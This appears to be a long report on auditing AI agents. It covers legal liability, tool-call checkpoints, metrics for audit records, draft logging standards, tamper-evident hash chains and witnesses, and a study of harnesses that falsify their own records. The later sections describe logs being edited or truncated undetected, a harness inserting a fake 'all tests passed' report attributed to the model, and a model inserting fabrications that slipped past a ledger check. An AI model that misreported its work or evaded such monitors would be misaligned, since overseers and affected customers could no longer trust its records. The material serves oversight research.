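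That seems fair between two companies, but less so for a consumer who cannot check a token. If courts treated the token as conclusive proof of what the agent was authorized to do, a company could tell customers anything through an agent and then point to a limit they had never seen. Agency law is also a poor fit for the leaked email. The customer whose details were leaked never relied on the agent's authority, so she would more likely sue for negligence or under data protection law.

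Chan and colleagues suggest that when people who run their own agents cause harm, courts could consider whether they had used identifiers and other visibility measures. Operators would then have a reason to adopt identifiers even if no law required them. Chan and colleagues compare this to the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy, which proposed shielding companies that follow best practice from private lawsuits. But a shield moves the cost of the harm to the victim. An identifier on the leaked email would help the customer find the operator but would not have prevented the leak, so she might reasonably object if it reduced her damages.

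The evidence a court needs depends on the rule it applies. Under strict liability, the customer would have to prove only that the operator's agent sent the email and that the email harmed her. An identifier and the mail server's log might be enough. In a negligence case, the court would also ask what the operator should have done, so it would need the permissions in force that day, any approval the agent received, earlier warnings, and the operator's reasons for giving the agent so much access. In the dispute over the machines, the court would need the delegation token and the supplier's record of whether it checked the token.

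Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, add that companies should distinguish an agent's access from its authority. The mail tool may let the agent write to anyone, although company policy lets it write only to staff. A court that saw only the tool's settings could wrongly conclude that the operator had approved the outside address. In their view, delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's legal duties, but good controls can help it show that it governed the agent responsibly. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly advises companies to build "defensible records" of how they reduced risk. Companies have an interest in keeping records that help their defense, but the customer also needs the records that could count against the company.

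Liability deters carelessness only if victims can trace the harm. Suppose the email agent leaks information 30 times a month and each leak costs someone $1,000. An extra check would prevent half of the leaks and cost the operator $10,000 a month. If the operator had to pay for every leak, the check would save it $15,000 a month, so it would buy the check. If victims could trace only one leak in five, the check would save only $3,000, and the operator would lose money by buying it. If identifiers let victims trace four in five, the check would save $12,000 and be worth buying again. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, accordingly treats visibility into agents as a priority for developers and regulators, and finds that it is still limited.

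### A checkpoint that also keeps the record

The same software can both prevent harm and support audits, so choosing one does not always mean giving up the other. Nian and colleagues describe a checkpoint between an agent's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. The checkpoint compares each call with the operator's policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of each call, the policy it applied and the result.

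Such a record can include blocked attempts, which a log of completed actions would omit. Suppose the email agent tries to send a message, the checkpoint blocks it, and the agent rewords the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of sent mail would contain one approved email. The checkpoint's record would also contain the blocked attempt, so the auditor could ask whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy. Audits can in turn improve permissions. If six months of records show that an agent has used only three of its twelve tools, the operator can remove the other nine.

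Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a checkpoint that works with 14 software frameworks for building agents, to show that this is practical. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99 per cent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay unless a call had to wait for a person. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent).

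The measurement of delay is the most convincing of these results. The perfect score against 48 attacks is weaker evidence. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of those an agent meets in use, that score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, since 0.94^48 is roughly 0.05. But people chose the attacks, and a curated set can't show how Aegis would cope with an attacker who studied it and adapted, or how often it would miss an agent's own mistakes, such as a summary that is sent to the right person but reveals too much.

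Even a low rate of false alarms can matter in daily use. If the email agent makes two tool calls for each of its 10,000 summaries, a rate of 1.2 per cent would interrupt 240 harmless calls a month. The test covered only 500 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent, or about 90 to 520 interruptions a month. An operator might loosen the policy to reduce these interruptions, but the checkpoint would then stop fewer harmful calls too.

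Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis records which agent made a call, and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. A delegation token could supply part of that chain if the checkpoint stored a reference to the token with each call.

Neither would have helped Trestman's patient much. The operator of the treatment planner wanted the cheapest of 100 plans, so the operator would have granted every permission its code needed. Aegis checks only a model's tool calls, so it would not have checked the ordinary code that the operator used to request 100 plans and discard 99 of them.

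## What an agent's record must contain

An agent's record is useful only if its designers chose the right things to include. A log of every tool call, for example, would miss the plans that Trestman's treatment planner discards. Nian and colleagues decide what to include by working backwards from the verdict an audit should reach. Several groups are drafting formats for the records.

### The five parts of a verdict

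Nian and colleagues write a defensible verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is an action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is what protects the evidence from changes. For an agent that emails summaries of customer files, a verdict might record that the agent sent a customer's details to an outside address (s) after a filter had blocked a first attempt (c), which broke the rule that mail stays inside the company (ν). It might also record that the agent was acting for a manager who had approved the message (r), and that the evidence is a log with signed entries (σ).

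Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record, and each property has two metrics. The last column gives values for a constructed run of the email agent.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metrics | Constructed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions in the record. Record fidelity: average share of required fields in the entries that exist | 0.8 and 0.9 |
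| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases | 0.67 and 2 steps |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record can reveal it | 0.5; no latency, as no violation was found |
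| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered | 0.7 and 1.5 links |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: from 0 (anyone can edit it unnoticed) to 3 (signed). Verification cost: time needed to check it | 0; nothing to verify |

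In this run, a manager asks for a summary of four customer files, one of them in French. The agent and its helpers take ten relevant actions in six phases:

1. The agent makes four database queries, one for each file.
2. It hands the French file to a translation agent, which calls an outside translation service.
3. It tries to email the summary, and a filter blocks the message.
4. A person approves a reworded version.
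5. The agent sends the new version.
6. It saves a copy.

The log omits the blocked attempt and the approval, so it has eight entries and action coverage is 8/10, or 0.8. It also lacks two of the six phases, so phase coverage is 4/6 and the gap burden is two steps.

Suppose each entry should have five fields: time, caller, tool, arguments and result. The four query entries lack the result, which is the customer data returned, and the other four entries are complete. Record fidelity is the average fraction of fields present across the eight entries, (4 × 0.8 + 4 × 1)/8 = 0.9.

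Seven of the ten actions have a full chain of responsibility from the email agent back to the manager. The entry for the translation service names only the translation agent, and the two missing actions have no chain. So attribution completeness is 0.7, and the average chain has (7 × 2 + 1)/10 = 1.5 links.

The company has four rules. Mail may go only to company addresses, and only a listed translation agent may receive customer files. An auditor can check both of these rules from the log. The other two rules are that a person must approve every message before it leaves, and that the agent may not send mail in a run in which it has read a field marked sensitive. An auditor can't check these from the log, because it lacks the approval and the query results. The decidability rate is therefore 2/4. The log's integrity strength is 0, because it sits in an ordinary database table that the operator's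 staff can edit.

### What the scores can hide

Record fidelity gives every field the same weight, so a record can score 0.9 and still lack the customer data at the centre of a complaint about disclosure. Action coverage has a similar weakness over many runs. If blocked attempts make up 1 per cent of an agent's actions, a log can omit all of them and still score 0.99.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, don't count because they describe how slow or laborious an audit would be. They acknowledge that they have no guidance on where to set the thresholds. An operator that chose its own could require only 0.8 for action coverage, and the run described above would pass on that metric. An open audit standard would need to set minimum values. It should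 probably also list actions that every log must include, since a high average can hide their omission.

An auditor who has only the log cannot calculate the coverage rate, because the log's eight entries don't show that there were ten actions. The auditor needs a second source, such as the mail server's own log or a test run whose steps the tester knows in advance. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phase coverage, which cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might help. For now, the metrics look more useful for testing a logging system before release than for judging a disputed run.

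The scores also depend on which actions count as relevant. Nian and colleagues list tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, and leave the exact set to each deployment. Ordinary code that picks the cheapest of 100 treatment plans is not obviously on the list, so the treatment planner could score perfectly even if its record omitted the selection.

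### How one missing field defeats a class of rules

When a machine checks a rule against a record, there are three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable from that record. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any field needed to decide it is missing from every entry that could bear on it, no matter how many other events the log contains. This follows because deciding the rule requires those entries to supply all the needed fields between them.

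Suppose an email blocked by a filter may be sent only after a person approves the new wording. To check that this rule was followed, an auditor needs the filter's decision, the text of both versions, and a record of who approved the new version and when. If the log format has no field for the approver, the auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed for any blocked email, even if the log records every other detail.

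A company may forbid people to approve their own requests, let only a department head approve sharing medical details, or make approvals expire after an hour. An auditor can't check these rules unless the record shows who approved each message and when. If that information is missing, the auditor can't treat the gap as a violation, because someone may have approved the message without leaving a trace, and can't treat it as compliance either.

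Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". Its converse is false, since a format can include an approver field that is blank in half the entries. But the result does suggest that anyone writing a standard should first settle the rules, then list the fields each rule needs, and require all of them.

The framework covers only structural rules, such as "tool X requires approval". The recipient in the original example complained that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. A complete log can show who approved the email and where it went, but deciding whether the text identifies a customer takes judgment. Nian and colleagues list rules that require such judgment as an open problem. A perfect score on policy checkability would therefore leave many real complaints unresolved.

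### The Auditability Card

To make the framework usable now, Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure called the Auditability Card. It asks six questions about an agent system:

1. Which policy-relevant actions does it record?
2. Which phases of a run does the record cover?
3. Which policies can a machine check against the record?
4. What chain of responsibility is available?
5. What protects the record from modification?
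6. What happens when logs are missing or detached from the output?

The paper proposes that research papers, benchmarks, agent frameworks and marketplaces for agent skills publish the card. It includes a completed card for Aegis, the paper's own checkpoint for tool calls. The answer to the sixth question is that Aegis has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.

A buyer could use the card to spot a gap before signing a contract. For the email agent, a vendor that answered honestly would disclose that the log omits blocked messages and approvals. An AIUC-1 auditor might accept a screenshot of the logging settings as evidence, but the screenshot shows only that logging is switched on. The card is still the vendor's own account, so somebody would have to test the answers.

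### How good are records now?

Nian and colleagues cite 617 security findings from a scan of six open-source agent projects. The scanner rated 269 of the findings critical, and in 64 per cent of cases a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These findings are only an indirect sign of how well the projects keep records, because the scan did not measure how many actions they log or which fields they keep. A tool that doesn't check its input may carry out an attacker's command, and its log may still record the command perfectly.

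The 617 findings are better read as warnings than as confirmed faults. The scanner placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automated sorting dismissed 615 of those as likely false alarms. Most of the 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its extensions, so the same share may not apply to the six projects. The scanner also comes from the same research group as the framework.

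*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) provides more direct evidence about completeness, though only from one recording tool, which its author built. In ten test scenarios, the tool captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. But it captured only about 65 per cent of the evidence the scenarios were supposed to produce, because it did not yet record some categories of event. An operator that logs all of its agent's calls may also be missing about a third of the evidence an auditor wants.

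### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes the log is gone and only the agents' text survives, for example after someone pastes it into a report. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, a method that can recover some of the missing information. As each agent writes, the method uses a secret key to slightly shift the agent's choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys then moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

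In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for the alternatives they tried.

The two sets of figures may measure different things, so the fall may be less severe than it looks. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, about the same as the method's lower score. The alternatives did much worse than guessing, so the second measure is probably stricter than a count of tokens. Either way, a score of about 22 per cent would be a poor basis for blaming an agent.

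The method also works only if the agent's operator had it running before anything went wrong. It identifies who wrote a passage and can't show what anyone did with it. Applied to the leaked email, it might show that the translation agent wrote the second paragraph, but not who approved the message or whether the filter had blocked an earlier version. Nian and colleagues accept that it does not replace logging.

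### Candidate formats

An open standard needs a format that different operators can share. Two of the most detailed proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one. An individual draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless its authors update it. The *Agent Audit Trail* draft gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, which is its author's aim rather than an IETF decision.

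Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is the closest to something an operator could adopt. Its August 2026 version requires 12 fields in every entry: the entry's identifier and time; the agent, its version and the session; the action's type, details and outcome; how well the agent's identity has been verified; two links to the previous entry; and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The March version lacked that last field, and a log written entirely after the event could conform to it without showing that any check had stopped anything.

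The August version would record the blocked email in an entry with the outcome "denied", written before the message could be sent. The approval is harder to record because the format has no action type for it. An operator could record it in the entry for escalation to a person or in an optional field for human intervention.

The draft's privacy rules create a larger gap. They forbid raw inputs and outputs in the record and allow only a hash of each tool call's arguments. An auditor would see that the agent called the mail tool, but not who the recipient was. By the reasoning of Nian and colleagues, the auditor could not tell from the record alone whether the agent had followed even the simple rule about company addresses. Operators may keep the content in a separate system, but the draft does not require them to. A standard would have to specify who keeps the content, for how long, and who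 may open it.

One optional field holds the number of alternatives an agent considered. For the treatment planner, that number could be 100. Trestman's patient would then learn that there had been a choice, but not what the other 99 plans were.

Operators should check the draft's legal claims before relying on them. The draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for the life cycle of AI systems, but it covers logging. The draft also still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the digital omnibus has postponed them.

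Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, put more weight on the links between records. They propose four types:

- Interaction records hold prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals.
- Action records describe a call to a tool or service at the point where it took effect.
- Delegation records state who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
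- Authorization transition records capture each change in what an agent may do.

Every record includes an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to it. An auditor could use these references to trace a sent email back through its approval to a manager's request. The auditor could also replay the authorization records in sequence to determine what the agent was allowed to do at 10:02, even if someone changed its permissions at 10:05. However, the field names are placeholders, and most of the formats are still on a list of proposed work.

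The formal standards have more authority but are less specific to agents. ISO/IEC 24970 sets requirements for logging events in AI systems of any kind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, already calls it a 2026 standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a listing from the European standards bodies, gives 14 June 2027 as the due date for the European edition.

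A separate European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. If it is published on time and the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses begin as scheduled on 2 December 2027, companies will have about six months to apply the standard before those duties begin.

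Many developers already share a vocabulary. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes conventions for naming the data that generative AI systems produce. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that tracing tools and the large cloud providers have largely converged on these conventions. He read the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that would reveal later changes to a stored trace. He has an interest in this finding because his own product reveals such changes.

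| Format and author | Status | What it records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail, by Sharif | Individual Internet-Draft, version 01 of 19 August 2026; expires 19 February 2027 | 12 required fields, including agent, action, outcome and timing | Content only as hashes; no action type for approvals |
| Architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual Internet-Draft, version 01 of 7 September 2026; expires 11 March 2027 | Interactions, actions, delegations and changes of authorization, linked by a shared identifier | Placeholder field names; depends on every party keeping records |
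| AIMS, an IETF draft on agent identity | At an early stage in April 2026 | Proposed fields for audit logs, alongside identity and authorization | Not a settled standard |
| ISO/IEC 24970, by the international standards bodies | Final draft in 2026; European edition due in June 2027 | Events in AI systems generally, with an information model | Not specific to agents |
| prEN 18229-1, by CEN-CENELEC | Draft, open for comment from May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 | Terms, requirements and guidance for logging | Unpublished; not specific to agents |
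| Conventions for generative AI, by the OpenTelemetry project | Widely used by tracing tools | Shared names for data from generative AI systems | No protection against edits in the eleven tools surveyed |

An operator choosing today could reasonably use OpenTelemetry's names for everyday monitoring and add the entries its own rules require, starting with blocked attempts and approvals. Committing to either Internet-Draft is riskier. A log that met every requirement in the March version of the *Agent Audit Trail* would have failed the August version because it lacked one field.

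### Who has to keep which records

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance on who is responsible for an agent's records. Agent developers build the logging system, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent, even across company boundaries.

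This division suits the email agent. Its developer would make sure the harness can log a blocked message, and the operator would make sure the log is kept. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the last duty depends on one company coordinating the agents, which is often not the case.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. To claim a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents went wrong. Each company keeps its own log in its own format and has its own reasons not to share it.

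Their solution is to pass a common identifier with every request. Each company keeps its own records under that identifier, and an auditor joins them later. Suppose the traveller's agent recorded that it asked for economy class, and the airline recorded that the agency asked for business class. The auditor can then trace the error to the agency, even if the agency kept no records. But if the airline's records are missing too, the auditor can't tell which of the two companies made the error.

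The method therefore tolerates some gaps if the companies on either side of each gap kept honest records. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that it cannot handle services that refuse to record what happened or operators that collude. Nothing obliges an airline to accept the identifier or to open its records to a stranger's auditor, either.

A drawback of the identifier is that it can reveal to each company roughly how large the task is and who took part before it, which an airline could use to study a rival agency's business. Companies could replace the list of earlier participants with a code at their own boundary, but then someone has to translate the code for the auditor. Nian and colleagues treat as unsolved the general problem of how several companies, each with part of the evidence, could support one verdict without any of them seeing the whole record. Until someone solves it, the traveller's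 best protection may be a contract that requires each company to keep the identifier, preserve its records for an agreed period and release the relevant entries when a customer complains.

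## Whether an outsider can trust the record

A record can contain every field an auditor needs and still be false. An auditor can use cryptography to detect changes made after the harness wrote the entries, but not to check whether the entries were true and complete when written.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the record of the agent that emails summaries of customer files has three entries: the agent read a file, a filter blocked its first message, and the agent sent a reworded one. In a hash chain, the software computes the first hash from entry 1, the second from entry 2 and the first hash, and the third from entry 3 and the second hash. If someone changes "blocked" to "allowed" in entry 2, anyone who recomputes the second hash will get a different value from the stored one. Replacing the stored second hash doesn't hide the change, because the third hash then fails to match.

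However, an operator that controls the whole file can delete entry 2 and recompute entry 3's hash from entry 3 and the first hash. The file then has two entries and a valid chain, with no sign that the filter blocked a message. Halo-record, the open-source logging program, has this weakness. Help Net Security gives the example of an operator that deletes the entries from an embarrassing Tuesday and recomputes the chain.

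The harness signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed an entry. Someone without the private key can't forge an entry, and an operator that has handed over a signed record can't easily disown it. If a customer already holds the signed three-entry version, the two-entry version will contradict it. But if nobody outside has a copy, the operator can sign the shorter chain. Seyedkazemi Ardebili, whose own product signs whole runs, concedes that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

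Some designs try to solve this by forbidding the software to hide anything. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, has one component control the agent, write and sign the log, and check it for inconsistencies. Sato calls this component "the sole source of audit truth" and requires that it not let anyone suppress an entry. At the lowest of three levels, though, the component is a library inside the operator's application, which also manages the signing key, so an operator who wanted to falsify its records could modify the library. Only the highest level requires both hardware that attests to the software it is running and a filing with an outside log.

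### What a witness adds

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores two numbers, the count of entries and the latest hash. After the third entry, it would store 3 and the third hash. When an auditor later receives a record with 50 entries, she recomputes the chain and compares the hash at position 3 with the one the witness holds. If the operator has deleted entry 2, the hashes will differ, and no one can feasibly construct other entries that produce the original hash.

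This protects only entries written before the witness last stored the numbers. If the email agent makes 20,000 tool calls a month and the witness stores the numbers every hour, about 28 entries are unprotected at a time. An operator that notices a leak within minutes could still remove the evidence.

A vendor that acts as its own witness gives its customers no assurance, as Help Net Security points out. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, intends to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. Vendors would then be paying for their own witness, which is the same conflict of interest that affects other audits. Publishing the two numbers would be a simple safeguard, because a customer who copied them could tell whether the service later changed them to suit a vendor.

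Kuan says vendors adopt the program "because it closes deals", though most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He also says AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logs. The version in force in spring 2026 listed that protection as supplemental.

### One entry among a million

A transparency log lets a person check one entry without reading the rest. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the root combines the hash of the pair A and B with the hash of the pair C and D. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, uses the two supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof,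 so twenty hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a million entries. A customer could confirm that the entry for her disputed email was in the log without seeing anyone else's.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with such trees. Its recorder puts each batch of 100 entries into a tree, hashes the tree's root together with the previous combined hash, and posts the result on a public blockchain. In tests, it typically added about 48 millionths of a second per entry.

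They also tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the final entry, which has no later entry to reveal them. An attacker who recomputed the later hashes would have defeated the chain every time, so the simulated attacker evidently didn't. With the trees added, the check revealed every edit and deletion. Only the outside posting revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two valid versions of the log and shows them to different inquirers.

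Posting to one of the lower-cost networks built on top of Ethereum is cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues project $2.30 for 100,000 entries, or 46 cents a month for the email agent's 20,000 entries. But at that volume, a tree of 100 entries fills only every 3.6 hours, and the operator can change the entries in it until then. Trees of ten would shorten the interval to about 22 minutes and cost $4.59 a month. A company that wants to check only its own staff can use storage that doesn't allow overwriting. Two companies that already agree on a neutral party can use its transparency log or timestamps. The blockchain is worth using mainly when companies get into a dispute without having agreed whom to trust.

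The recorder also encrypts each entry under a separate key, so an operator could open three entries out of a thousand for an auditor. If a court made the operator hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in the batch would become readable. The blockchain holds only hashes, so if the operator loses or withholds the entries, the auditor can prove that a log existed but can't read it. The design also doesn't guarantee a complete record, because an action that bypasses the recorder never produces an entry.

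The IETF is working to standardise this kind of filing through SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). An operator signs a statement, which might contain the count and latest hash of its agent's record, and sends it to a transparency service. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone who later receives the statement and its receipt can check both without asking the operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz build their audit architecture on these receipts because the receipts make it impossible to deny later that a record existed. But the service doesn't check whether the filter really blocked a message. If the harness left out the entry for the block before the operator filed the statement, the receipt will still be valid even though the record is incomplete.

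### Records that are false from the start

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from September that was revised in November, examines whether someone who wasn't present at an agent's run can check the record of it. The study begins with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A language model searched each framework's code for a record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written itself, and found none. Three frameworks had an append-only audit log, but a reader had to trust the framework that wrote it.

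Dai and colleagues also rated the frameworks on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 2 requires a second writer outside the framework. Fourteen were at level 0, meaning they either kept no durable session record or rewrote the record in normal operation. The other two were at level 1. Grading by a model from another vendor also found that none of the sixteen kept a record an outsider could check. People rechecked only one of the sixteen findings, which the two models had graded differently, and upheld it. The survey excluded products whose source is not public, such as Claude Code.

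Dai and colleagues next modified aider, a harness for programming tasks, to falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a passage in which the model appeared to report that it had rerun the tests and all had passed. A hash chain over the record verified in all 28 runs because the software had computed correct hashes of false entries. Such a chain, if signed, would get the top score of 3 on the integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use, but it would still be on rung 1 of the ladder.

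Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. When GPT-5.5 ran inside SWE-agent, another programming harness, it sometimes requested several tool calls at once or included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. SWE-agent rejected these replies and prompted the model to try again, but its saved record omitted both the replies and the rejections. The records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model requested, with gaps in 19 of 28 runs. If a harness handled the email agent's blocked messages this way, its record would show an auditor only the successful attempt.

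### What readers of the record noticed

Dai and colleagues then tested whether careful readers could make up for these weaknesses. They ran five programming harnesses (aider, Cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreated real production faults in small invented projects, such as a "dry run" option that changed data anyway. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. Further runs used models from DeepSeek and OpenAI.

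Three models read the records and answered questions about what the agent had done, what the original fault was, and whether anyone had altered the record. For the last question, Dai and colleagues made 115 pairs, each with an original record and an altered copy. A panel of volunteers did similar work on a smaller scale.

| Reader | Identified the fault | Recognised an altered copy | Wrongly flagged an original |
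|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 56 of 115 | 6 of 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 98 of 115 | 48 of 115 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 56 of 115 | 23 of 115 |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 42 of 115 | 11 of 115 |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many records, including 42 per cent of the originals. Claude was best at telling altered records from originals, but still missed about half of the alterations. If 100 of an operator's 10,000 monthly records were false, Claude would catch about 49 and, even with its low rate of false alarms, wrongly flag more than 500. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

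Omissions were particularly hard to notice. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether aider records were faithful, it rejected all 14 falsified records that contained an invented test report, but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek rejected honest records more often than those with a missing reply.

The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each had to cite passages to support its answers and say which were corroborated by something other than the agent's own account. A fixed rule then labelled each passage by who had written it. On the runs with GPT-5.5, Claude claimed corroboration for 90 per cent of its citations, while the rule supported 60 per cent. DeepSeek claimed it for 92 per cent, while the rule supported 45 per cent. Across all the comparisons, the models' claims exceeded the rule's figure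 by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Even the rule was lenient, because it allowed tool output that the harness had copied into the record. On the original 140 runs, only 16 to 22 per cent of citations pointed to material that the harness had not written. The models were therefore often right about the fault, but they relied mostly on material the harness had written. That may be enough for a programmer fixing a bug, but it is not enough for a customer in a dispute with the operator.

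### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues propose a separate process that keeps its own account of the run, called a ledger. One part sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. Another logs each program the agent starts and each file it changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Messages that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the record, while passages that appear only in the record were fabricated or rewritten. The comparison needs no judgment from a reader. The core of the system is about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format.

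The comparison found the falsehood in all 28 aider runs. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed every rule before the records existed. They then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5 and altered copies of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it reported genuine gaps in 15 of SWE-agent's records.

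Setting the rules in advance matters because, in an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. That number fell to one only after Dai and colleagues read the records and exempted more kinds of harmless mismatch. The later result of 0 in 84 is more convincing, but it is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, which could mean up to about 350 false alarms a month at 10,000 runs a month.

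An attacker who knows the rules is a harder test. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts with new wording failed. All 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the run succeeded, because the rules required only that the sentence appear somewhere in the ledger. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline records.

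In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the log of the model's traffic also showed a pass. The log of programs had the test's real exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the test failed. A second writer therefore needs evidence of what the agent did as well as what the model received. For the email agent, the equivalent of the exit code would be the mail server's own log entry.

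These results come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, in a sandbox that the researchers controlled. The researchers also made the alterations themselves, and a dishonest operator might choose others. When they later tested Cline and opencode under the same rules, the comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarm. The comparison can't check the prompts that a harness writes, because no other party has a record of them, or the text of a run's last tool result, because it never goes back to the model. The one rewrite missed in the main test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such a result.

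The overhead is modest. The proxy typically delayed a model call by about a millisecond. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although more compact storage would have reduced this to 1.08 times.

The larger limitation is that the main design assumes an honest operator and a dishonest harness. In a customer's dispute, the operator is usually the party under suspicion, and because it would run both the harness and the ledger, it could rewrite the two to match. Dai and colleagues therefore compared their ledger with the copies the model's provider had stored. All 708 model calls in the main test matched exactly.

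### Who could be the second writer

Any company whose service an agent uses can keep its own record of the run. Kühlewind and Birkholz want separate records from the user, the agent and the outside service, because the agent's own record isn't enough to give a third party proof the operator can't dispute. They have not tested particular services in this role. For the email agent, the obvious candidates are the mail gateway that delivers its messages, the authorization server that issues its permissions, and the company that provides its model, each of which would record a different part of the run.

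| Event | Mail gateway | Authorization server | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a customer file | Nothing | The permission, and the time of any new token | The request, and the contents the harness passed to the model |
| A filter blocks the first message | The attempt, if the filter runs in the gateway | Nothing | The proposed message, and the refusal if the harness reported it |
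| A person approves a new version | Nothing | The approval, if it takes the form of a new grant | Whatever the harness told the model |
| The message leaves | Recipient, time and text | Nothing | The request to send, and the result the harness reported |

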